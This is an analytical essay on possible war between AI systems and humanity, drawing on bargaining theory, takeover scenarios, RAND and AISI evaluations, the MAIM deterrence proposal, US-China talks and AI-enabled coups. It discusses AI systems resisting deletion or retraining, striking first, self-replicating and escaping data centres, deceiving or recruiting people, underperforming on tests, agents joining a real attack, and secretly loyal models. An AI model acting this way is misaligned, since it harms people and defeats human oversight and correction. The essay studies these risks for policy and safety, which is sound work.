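| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
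|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If one side thinks the other will show restraint with probability q, its own restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above 0.5. So a side that thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to wage total war should wage it too, even though both would prefer a limited war.

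The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states limit their wars by using focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, because each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and that biological weapons may not affect them. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, where bombing them would kill people.

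Fearon doubts that stag hunts cause wars, because the two sides could easily solve the problem by talking. He was discussing the decision to attack first, but the same reasoning applies here. With Goldstein's numbers, however, talking may not be enough. A side that plans total war also gains if the other holds back, since it gets 0.3 instead of 0.1. It would therefore promise restraint too, so the other side learns little from the promise.

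AI systems may share more focal points with people than Goldstein assumes. In one of Schelling's games, players who cannot communicate win a prize if they all name the same positive number, and they tend to choose 1. A language model trained on human writing would probably choose 1 as well, and it could identify the acts that people regard as crossing a line. It might still have no reason to avoid those acts if people had nothing comparable to spare in return.

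### Would rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems with human-level abilities the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The purpose is to give both sides more to lose from a war, so the proposal does not depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything.

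Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them as it likes. It has a commercial reason to replace any system whose goals only partly match its own, and the police and courts will take its side. A capable system with different goals therefore has a reason to act against all of them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

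These payoffs assume a large advantage for whoever strikes first. Fearon doubts that such advantages often make attack the best choice regardless of what the other side does. European leaders before 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. In his view, first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

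Threats of punishment would not help in this game, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A simple right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose people keep making the systems work for them but treat the systems somewhat better. People must leave the systems more than 1,000 to keep them from attacking, and must keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the systems alone. Both are possible if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is 3,999. People would also lose by granting the right and gain nothing from it, so AI systems would have good reason to expect people to withdraw it.

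Contracts differ because trade makes both sides better off. A contract not to fight would be useless, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein instead envisage small deals, in which an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack, and further trade adds to that total.

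This calculation leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that more trades were necessary, but that is true only if the discounting is very weak. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from an attack only if δ is above 0.9994. That is a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one trade a day, but only 0.7 per cent with one trade a month. The payoffs and thresholds are only illustrative, but a sufficiently impatient side will prefer to attack however long the trade could last. A system that expects its maker to replace it after a year of daily trades would expect to gain about 1,100 from trading, far less than from an attack.

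Even with trade, each side might attack because it fears the other will. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so the prisoner's dilemma has become another stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could serve as a focal point, because people mostly expect one another to follow it.

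There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. That is a fairly good record, but none of these cases involved one group that was about to become many times more powerful than the other.

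### When trade feeds the power shift

In the trade model, the spoils of an attack stay the same however long the two sides have traded, so the model leaves out the problem of a growing rival. The earlier two-round example can include both trade and a growing rival. Suppose that peaceful trade enlarges the good by an amount g in each round and that people capture all of the gain. In the dangerous case, where the AI side's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.9, people's total from peace becomes 1.19 + 2g. An early war would give them 1.44, so trade would prevent the war if g were more than 0.125, an eighth of the disputed good.

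But trade may also make the AI side stronger, especially if people pay for its services with computing power. In the milder case, the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, and peace was worth 1.55 to people. If trade adds 0.05 to each round but raises that chance to 0.8, peace is worth only 2.1 − 0.72 = 1.38 to people, so they do better by attacking first. In that case, rights meant to make the shift in power safe would cause a war by speeding up the shift.

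Salib and Goldstein think the risk that AI systems would use their rights to empower themselves is less serious than it looks. They argue that a system that owns property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud, violence or gathering too much power. This is a reasonable answer as long as courts can collect the fines. Salib and Goldstein also argue that, because of comparative advantage, trade could remain worthwhile for AI systems even after they surpass people at every task. If that is wrong, the gains from trade shrink just as AI systems become most dangerous.

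### Measurement, caps and votes

Goldstein also recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games that include AI systems. These could bring the two sides' estimates of the odds closer together. But accurate estimates would not prevent a war over a power shift, and they could make one more likely by showing people how little time they had left. Testers would also have to deal with systems that had a reason to do badly on the tests.

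Limits on the growth of AI capabilities address the power shift directly. In the two-round example without trade, capping the AI side's chance of winning at 0.6 would prevent war. The AI side should welcome the cap, since it would get 0.54 under it but only 0.36 from an early war. Fearon likewise argues that states can have a reason to limit their own growth to avoid being attacked. The cap has to hold, however. Goldstein would limit the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems, but companies competing to build them have a strong commercial reason to allow such improvement.

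Goldstein would create focal points by making the two sides more alike. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems physical bodies. Governments could give AI systems a territory, and he suggests Antarctica. A territory would create a border that both sides could recognise, but it would also give the AI side a base from which to fight. Goldstein also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish price lists for acts of war. An updated list might match each human city with a particular computing cluster.

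Goldstein also suggests bringing AI systems into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies have almost never fought one another. In their article, however, he and Salib call political rights "probably superfluous". The historical record may not apply to AI systems, because it comes from countries whose voters could die in a war and could not copy themselves. If a system can make a million copies of itself overnight, a democracy would also have to decide whether to give it one vote or a million.

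### Who would keep the agreement?

The bargaining model applies only where both sides are strong enough to hurt each other. One reader of Goldstein's paper objected online that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that an AI disaster might resemble one more than a conflict with a rival state. Another doubted that "human level" covers a wide stretch of AI progress. If the stretch is narrow, AI systems might pass through it before anyone had time to bargain. Goldstein accepts that the model doesn't help when one side is vastly stronger, and compares that situation to people stepping on anthills. Fighting then does the stronger side almost no harm, so d falls towards zero and the bargaining range disappears. He and Salib expect systems of middling power to predominate in the short and medium term, but the model cannot support that forecast.

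Neither side is really a single party, either. Goldstein replies that the model covers any AI force with enough power to compete with states, whether it is a single system, many copies of one system or a union of different systems. He imagines AI systems first organizing strikes and sharing funds, then setting up police forces and collecting taxes. Even without a government of their own, they could fight a civil war inside an existing state. Hundreds of agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face, so current systems can already work together to some extent. But cooperating in an attack is much easier than making every copy of a system respect a settlement.

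One of Goldstein's remedies is to build AI systems in many different designs, so that they struggle to organise against people. This might well make a war less dangerous, but it would also make a treaty harder to reach, because no one could sign it on behalf of the AI systems and enforce it.

People have a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein note that a company replacing a misaligned system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system fights back. A government that promised AI systems safety would therefore have to restrain its own companies. Leaders may also have private reasons to want a war. Goldstein mentions that they could blame AI for lost jobs, and that some historians think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982 to distract people from trouble at home.

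Finally, a promise is worth little if the party that made it may not exist when it is due. Developers copy, retrain and replace their models. If a system agrees to a deal and its developer then retrains it, the new version may lack the goals that made the deal attractive, and it is unclear whether the old promise binds it. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, though they think many copies with identical goals could act as one party if they could coordinate.

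The proposed rights would help a little, because a system that nobody may destroy at will can plan further ahead. But they could also make it harder for developers to delete or retrain a system that turns out to have bad goals. A law could still allow a shutdown after a fair hearing, much as courts can jail people who have rights, but engineers who found a system copying itself out of a data centre would not have time for one.

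## Could machines defeat humanity?

The bargaining model takes the AI side's chance of winning as given, but nobody has a good way of estimating it. Two arguments suggest that it could be high. One is that AI systems only about as capable as people could win because there could be so many of them. The other is that a system far more intelligent than anyone alive could win. Both arguments cover only what would happen if AI systems attacked, not why they would.

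Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody, which excludes lesser harms such as misleading voters.

### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more compute than running one copy, so once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies. He takes his figures from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running roughly 300 million copies for a year.

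That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies can also run around the clock. If each does as much per hour as a person who works 2,000 hours a year, together they would do the work of about 1.4 billion people. Karnofsky expects their number to grow further as they earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

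The result is very sensitive to the two inputs. Karnofsky's running cost, for example, is only about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 320,000 |

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10³⁰ operations. Anyone who expects human-level AI in the next few years must therefore expect training it to take much less computation than Karnofsky assumed. That would mean fewer copies, unless running each one also takes less computation.

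Current language models allow a rough check. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it learns from. Running the model takes about two for each token it processes. The training compute could therefore process about three times as many tokens as the model learned from, whatever the model's size. The compute used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could process 90 trillion, enough for about 57,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year. Even if each copy did the work of ten people, together they would do the work of about 570,000. The true figure could be higher, because developers now use extra compute to let models practise tasks, and they own other computers besides those they use for training.

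As Karnofsky assumed, training a model takes vastly more computing power than running a copy. But his figure of 300 million copies doesn't apply to models trained in this way. Half a million tireless experts could still do enormous damage, but they would not outnumber humanity.

One reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if a company spent nearly all its money on training and could not afford to run the copies. He replied that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had succeeded. That seems right, but his premise that the copies would all work together against people, which he assumes for the sake of argument, is harder to defend. He thinks systems built in similar ways might well share many goals. Even small differences could matter, though, once the systems had something to divide among themselves. In OpenAI's July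 test, hundreds of agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, although a single company was running them all.

Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if people built only a few human-level systems. If large amounts of computing power were poorly protected or available to rent, one escaped system could use it to multiply. In that case, the argument depends on whether a system can copy itself and pay for its own upkeep without anyone noticing.

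### Defeat by superior intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose to an artificial superintelligence, even without large numbers of AIs. The relevant chapter of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "We'd Lose". According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, a superintelligence "would crush us" in a contest that would not even be close. In an online supplement with the same title as the chapter, they warn against relying on attempts to counter, contain or keep up with such a system.

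Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an earlier version of this argument. A system far better than people at research would improve itself and invent technology that nobody else had. It would also be better at strategy, so it would avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. If it judged correctly, there would be no long war, because people would learn of the conflict only when it was too late to affect the result.

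Paul Scharre, who writes about AI and warfare, makes a popular form of the argument in an interview with BBC Science Focus. He asks whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans, and notes that the best chess grandmasters can no longer compete with the best programs. These comparisons make it plausible that a large gap in ability would be decisive, but they don't show how large it would have to be. In chess, both sides start with equal pieces. And an unarmed person alone in a forest would be in danger, because people owe their power over chimpanzees to tools and knowledge built up over thousands of generations.

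A superintelligence would also need time to turn ideas into machines. Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new technology, with two years spent thinking and eight spent on experiments and construction. A system that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. If better theories let it skip half of the experiments and construction, it would need four. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this objection in their book. How much it matters depends on how many experiments a very good theory can replace, and nobody knows that for an intelligence that does not yet exist. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, reasonably says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

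The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), disputes an earlier step in the argument. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then the most intelligent people are not running the world. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and work together under it, and training a model to write excellent code does not give it that authority.

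Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and could have whatever skills a successful politician has. He also thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Trevithick did not rule anyone, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

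One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies would form a group of this kind. Physicists and politicians may lack each other's skills, but one system could have both and would not have to persuade a rival to cooperate. The reply works only if the copies do cooperate and somebody gives them access to the physical world. Patel therefore has a good objection to the idea of a lone genius in a data centre, but his point about groups helps Karnofsky's case.

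### What RAND could not rule out

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, approached the question as a sceptic. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

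The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread.

Pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to find and kill communities that had cut themselves off. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that RAND could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

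They judged that deliberately overheating the planet would be a true extinction threat, and so might disprove their hypothesis. Overheating it would require huge industrial capacity and years of concealment, and they found it unclear what AI would contribute. The danger comes from that capacity, which people could misuse without any AI.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. The team also warned that several kinds of attack combined could cause extinction even if no single kind could, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

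This analysis is reassuring about extinction but much less so about defeat in Karnofsky's sense. A system could seek power without intending to kill everyone, and it could keep people alive as its maintainers. It would then need to meet only two of RAND's four requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive. Once it had defeated humanity, it could also take its time over any further action.

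RAND considered only means of killing that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence might find others. That is possible, but the same objection would apply to any list of threats, so it is more a reason for uncertainty than evidence that such means exist. New technology would still require materials, energy, and somebody or something to build it.

### Who would keep the lights on?

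An AI system cannot run without electricity, cooling and working chips. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, crews repair power lines after storms, and factories in a few countries make advanced chips using equipment and chemicals from many others. The Sociable quotes RAND's conclusion that if enough people died, the infrastructure on which AI depends "would almost certainly shut down".

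Some parts of this system would fail much sooner than others. If a tenth of the working chips broke each year and nobody made new ones, 59 per cent would still work after five years and 35 per cent after ten. But a coal power station could run out of fuel within weeks. An AI side that won a war by killing its opponents might therefore have years' worth of chips and no electricity to run them. Such a war would destroy much of what the AI side was fighting for, which in the bargaining model leaves a lot of room for a deal.

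A hostile AI system's dependence on human workers protects people from extermination better than from subjugation, because the system could pay workers, deceive them about whom they were working for, or threaten them. Technicians would not know to refuse if they didn't realize they were working for an enemy. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might recruit human allies to rent property and servers, so that everything looked like an ordinary business.

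An AI system could also wait until robots had replaced the workers. RAND researchers thought in May 2025 that AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Machines that destroy things are more advanced than machines that maintain them. Scharre describes a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an AI pilot easily beat a human pilot in simulated air combat. Skill in air combat doesn't help with physical repairs, such as fixing an electrical transformer in the rain.

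As of October 2026, no country could run its power grid or make advanced chips without human workers. This dependence is an obstacle to a machine takeover, but progress in robotics weakens it long before removing it. Suppose that keeping data centres running takes 1,000 different physical jobs and robots learn to do 950. The machines would still need people for the other 50, because the data centres could stop without them. But they would need far fewer people, who would be easier to bribe or guard. To end the dependence completely, robots would also have to mine the materials and build and repair other robots.

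### What the tests measure

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios writes that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers have measured some of these abilities, and most are improving quickly.

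The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

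The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as the newer and earlier versions did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which includes industrial control equipment and which no model had solved before. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the models it tested afterwards beat that trend.

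These simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI gave the model access and told it to attack, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Real targets may be much harder, although the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get into a real company's systems.

Defeating a society would mean taking over many networks at nearly the same time. Suppose a plan requires control of 20 networks, and each attack has an independent 60 per cent chance of success. The whole plan would work about once in 27,000 times with one try at each network, and about 27 per cent of the time with three tries at each. Retries therefore help an attacker greatly, but real defenders would probably notice a failed attack and warn the others. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should show how much difference the defences make.

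The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The tests use simplified versions of the tasks a system would need to complete to copy itself to other computers, and the institute had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The results cover models released up to October 2025. Even a system that passed every test would, after escaping, have to keep paying for powerful hardware while people looked for it. Karnofsky's scenario of a single system that multiplies begins with the ability to self-replicate, but also requires the copies to earn money and stay hidden.

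Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 online conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included world champion debaters who had cash incentives and time to prepare. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement, and none of the human persuaders reliably beat it.

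AI's advantage in persuasion came largely from speed. When researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

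Getting a stranger to part with 21 pence is very different from getting an engineer to help overthrow a government. But a hostile system might need only a few accomplices in the right places. If it approached ten million people and one in 10,000 knowingly helped, it would gain 1,000 accomplices, but any of the other 9,999,000 people could report the offer. The system would do better to hide its purpose and ask for favours that looked harmless. These experiments don't measure how well it could keep that up over several years.

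## Would the fighting be between people instead?

People could go to war with each other over AI, or use it as a weapon, even if no AI system rebelled. Supporters of more powerful machines could fight the people trying to stop them, a government could bomb a rival's data centres, or a president could send obedient robots against parliament.

### The artilect war

Hugo de Garis, who has worked on artificial brains in Japan and China, expects people to fight each other on the largest scale. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that the question of which species should be dominant on Earth would probably become the main issue in world politics, and he called for a world conference on it. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he forecast that the dispute would lead to a war late this century that would kill billions. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is his name for a machine vastly more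 intelligent than people. He told Bayley, a journalist at Vice, that he rejects the *Terminator* scenario because people would become alarmed and turn on each other before the machines were very smart.

De Garis calls the people who want to build artilects Cosmists. He expects them to treat the project almost as a religion, in which humanity is a stepping stone to a higher form of being. Their opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects would exterminate people as pests, and would rather kill a few million Cosmists than take that risk. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

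De Garis sees no room for compromise, because people either build artilects or they don't. The Cosmists also can't take the risk alone, since hostile artilects would kill Terrans too. He once considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, but thought some Terrans would worry about the machines coming back. The Cyborgs make matters worse, because Terrans see little difference between an artilect and a person who has turned mostly into one. The Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they have to strike first, and the Cosmists know this and arm themselves.

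The deadline is the most convincing part of this argument. The claim that there is no middle course is the weakest, because governments could allow machines up to some level of ability, license the larger projects, or delay them all by ten years.

De Garis gets his death toll by extending a graph of major wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths grow at a steady rate from 1 million in 1815 to 50 million in 1945, they reach about 4 billion by 2090. If the 1945 figure is 100 million, they reach 17 billion, about twice the number of people now alive. He also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and killed perhaps 20 million people. The curve gives about 5 million for that year. A war late this century could still kill billions, but so could a nuclear war today, and the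 graph is not evidence of whether people would fight over AI.

As further evidence of a bitter split, de Garis reports that when he asks his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, the vote is usually between 60–40 and 40–60. But he also says that most people are, like him, highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people can split evenly in a vote without wanting to kill anyone over it.

De Garis forecasts political parties, then assassinations of company bosses and arson at robot factories, and finally a Terran coup against a world government. In 2026, people have so far argued over slowing AI mainly through letters, laws and elections. Isolated attacks would not confirm his forecast, which requires organised camps. The sides also look different from the ones he described. Some of the people who give the highest odds of extinction work or used to work at the companies building the systems.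 De Garis was running a four-year artificial brain project when he wrote the 2008 paper. Donald Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His stated reason is American leadership rather than cosmic destiny.

People who lose a vote on AI policy can try again at the next election, which gives them a reason to stay peaceful. That reason disappears if they think the decision will become irreversible before then, for example because they expect artilects in two years and the election is four years away.

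Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would make the deadline more pressing. The Cosmists would probably have the best ones, so the Terrans would have to use machines they distrust or send people to fight the Cosmists' machines. Such weapons would also let a small group of fanatics fight without persuading ambivalent people to join an army.

### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

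Governments could go to war over AI without any such ideology. De Garis expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to push AI forward because neither could risk letting the other get ahead. If one country expects another to gain a lasting lead, it may prefer to fight while it still can, like the declining side in the two-round bargaining example. A lead might last because the leader's AI keeps improving itself and pulling further ahead, or because the leader uses AI to find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons.

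In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this danger to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and expecting this would give states less reason to try.

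Rivals would have a reason to intervene if a state were building a superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that the state could threaten its rivals if it kept control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone if it lost control.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because in a nuclear standoff each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, so both can stay safe by doing nothing. Under MAIM, each side threatens to attack first, and a state that waits too long may lose for good. Each side therefore has to judge when a project has become dangerous, even though much of the progress is software inside a guarded building. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises nine in ten of those bids but also mistakes one ordinary project in 20 for a bid. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 18 and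 wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

Sabotage might also gain too little time, because destroying a data centre does not erase what the engineers have learned. If the leader is a year ahead and each successful attack sets it back three months, a rival needs four successes to catch up. If each attack has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that the first four all succeed is about 24 per cent. A strike on a nuclear power's territory could also start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

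MAIM relies heavily on threats of cyberattack. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) notes that cyber deterrence in general is difficult because it requires proving a secret advantage without losing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and the practical task is to make those threats less likely to cause a war. This is a good reply to people who want governments not to make such threats, but it is less helpful with false alarms, because a government that is certain to act on a warning is more dangerous when the warning is wrong.

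Lindsay, a security specialist at Georgia Tech, also doubts that an advantage in AI would translate easily into victory. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. He discounts simple scenarios of robot wars or Chinese military dominance. If he is right, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than governments fear, though their fear may still lead them to attack. Lindsay was writing in November 2024 and treats AI largely as a prediction tool that leaves the hard judgements to people. That description is less accurate for AI agents that plan and carry out their own attacks.

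For states, autonomous weapons may matter mainly because they change how much war destroys. If robots reduced the share of the disputed good that war destroys from 20 per cent to 5, the bargaining range, meaning the settlements both sides prefer to war, would shrink to a quarter of its width. But the same weapons can do more damage to the other side, and Lindsay points to Ukraine, where both armies use drones in a long war of attrition.

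Robots can also make a threat less convincing, because sending soldiers shows that a government will accept losses, and it may be sending robots because it won't. Lindsay suggests that an enemy might respond by attacking civilians instead of fighting the robots. He cites research finding that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

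Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked it.

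The incident channel could prevent one kind of accidental war. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

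US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

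Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua used broader language, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

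The military promise is vague. Bessent did not say what counts as a major action or how each side would check the other's compliance. Even an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a list of targets is technically involved in the decision. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a ban on autonomous weapons, which would go much further.

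These agreements mainly address accidents and misunderstandings. They do little to help when a government correctly believes it is falling behind, and the chip restrictions give China more reason to believe that. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A coup without soldiers

Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs thousands of people to go along with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the AI strategy research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need, even in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers.

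Today soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In 1973 the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but their refusal helped turn it into a national scandal. In a government staffed by AI systems that obeyed only the president, no official could refuse such an order.

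Davidson and colleagues think this could happen gradually. During a crisis, an army might rush to deploy robots that it had trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. The robots might then follow an illegal order from the head of state, even though nobody had designed them for a coup. The head of state would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

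The head of an AI company could instead give its systems a secret loyalty. Once AI does most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell it to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass it on to the next, and eventually the army could buy robots that were secretly loyal to the executive. Davidson and colleagues admit that this would be very difficult now, because the deception that researchers can train into models is crude and easy to find.

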